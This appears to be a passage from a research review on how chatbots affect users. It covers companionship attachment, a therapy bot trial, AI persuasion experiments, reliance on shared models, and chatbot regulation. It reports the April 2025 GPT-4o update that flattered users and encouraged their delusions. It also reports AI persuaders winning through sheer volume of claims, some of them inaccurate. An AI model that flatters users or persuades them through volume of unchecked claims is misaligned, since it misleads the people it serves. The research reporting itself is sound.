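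*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a larger experiment by Kirk and colleagues, who randomly assigned 3,532 people to versions of a model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but grew more attached to them. A month of conversation did not detectably improve their wellbeing. Other experiments have found that a single chat briefly relieves loneliness. These findings can both be true, since short-term relief does not necessarily lead to lasting improvement.

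Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, did better. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested it on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, users' symptoms had fallen significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in. A waiting list is an easy comparison, though, because people on it get no attention.

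Rare harms are hard to study in trials of this size. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, over a million people, had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 participants would include only one or two such people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, and some of these people may have had nobody else to tell. But even a small flaw in how the model responds to them could affect thousands.

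### Persuasion in a trial and in a country

The evidence on persuasion is unusually strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

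| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

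AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters, apparently because it produced more text. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The chat software held the human persuaders back by blocking prepared text from being pasted in, and they might do better in person or with people who already trust them.

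AI also raised more money than human canvassers. In the final experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with chatting about something neutral, talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and talking to AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Only £1 was at stake, so this may not carry over to large donations or votes.

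Most of the effect on opinions faded within five to ten months of the conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect among those who answered had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people got another chance to donate, neither kind of conversation made a detectable difference.

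Changing opinion across a country is much harder than changing it in a trial, where participants were paid to read long messages that most people would ignore. Even if a campaign got 5% of adults into such a conversation, average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points ten months later. Opponents could also run the same campaign in the other direction. Still, a shift of half a point just before a very close election could matter. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

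Campaigns may not be the main route to political persuasion, however. People already ask chatbots about politics on their own, so there is no need to get their attention first. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Their experiments tested models that were told to persuade, so this is a possibility rather than a finding.

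### When everyone relies on the same service

People who always ask a chatbot gradually stop practising the skill it replaces, and other sources of help may shrink as they lose users. In an earlier Pew study cited in Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, people clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary and 15% when it didn't. Websites that depend on visitors for income lose money as a result. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in countries where ChatGPT was unavailable. The programmers probably got their answers faster, but other people can't look up those answers later because the chats are private.

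A change to a widely used model reaches all its users at once, so a bad update can affect hundreds of millions of people before anyone notices. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and made it so flattering that it praised bad ideas and encouraged people's delusions. The company withdrew the update within days. That August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 overnight. So many users complained of losing a model they were attached to that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

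Outages have mostly been a nuisance so far. ChatGPT failed for many users for much of 10 June 2025, with no known lasting harm. Whether reliance is worth the risk depends on how much the tool helps, how much skill fades and how often the tool fails. Colonoscopy software could raise detection by eight points while it works, as in the pooled trials, and leave doctors six points worse without it, as in Poland. In that case, patients benefit overall if the software works in more than 43% of examinations, and ordinary outages are far too rare to push it below that level. A long failure that hit every hospital at once would be worse than this average suggests, as with the clinics that share one AI provider. No such failure has happened yet, but it becomes more likely as more services depend on a few models, even if those models stop improving.

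### Rules for everyday AI

Governments have begun to regulate chatbots that imitate people. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours, bring in a human when somebody threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to children. It would also have required providers to give notice before withdrawing a feature. This was one of the few attempts to deal with sudden changes to a service people rely on. Before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents.

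California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours to take a break. The European Union requires companies to make clear to users that a chatbot is a machine, and bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm.

Reminders after two or three hours of use would affect almost none of the people in the OpenAI and MIT study, who averaged five minutes a day. They are aimed at the few very heavy users, and it isn't known whether they make those users less lonely. Labels may not protect people from persuasion, because in earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling readers that AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive. There is better evidence for changing how the product works, such as having an AI tutor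 withhold answers or a human step in during a crisis, but those changes are harder for a regulator to specify and check.
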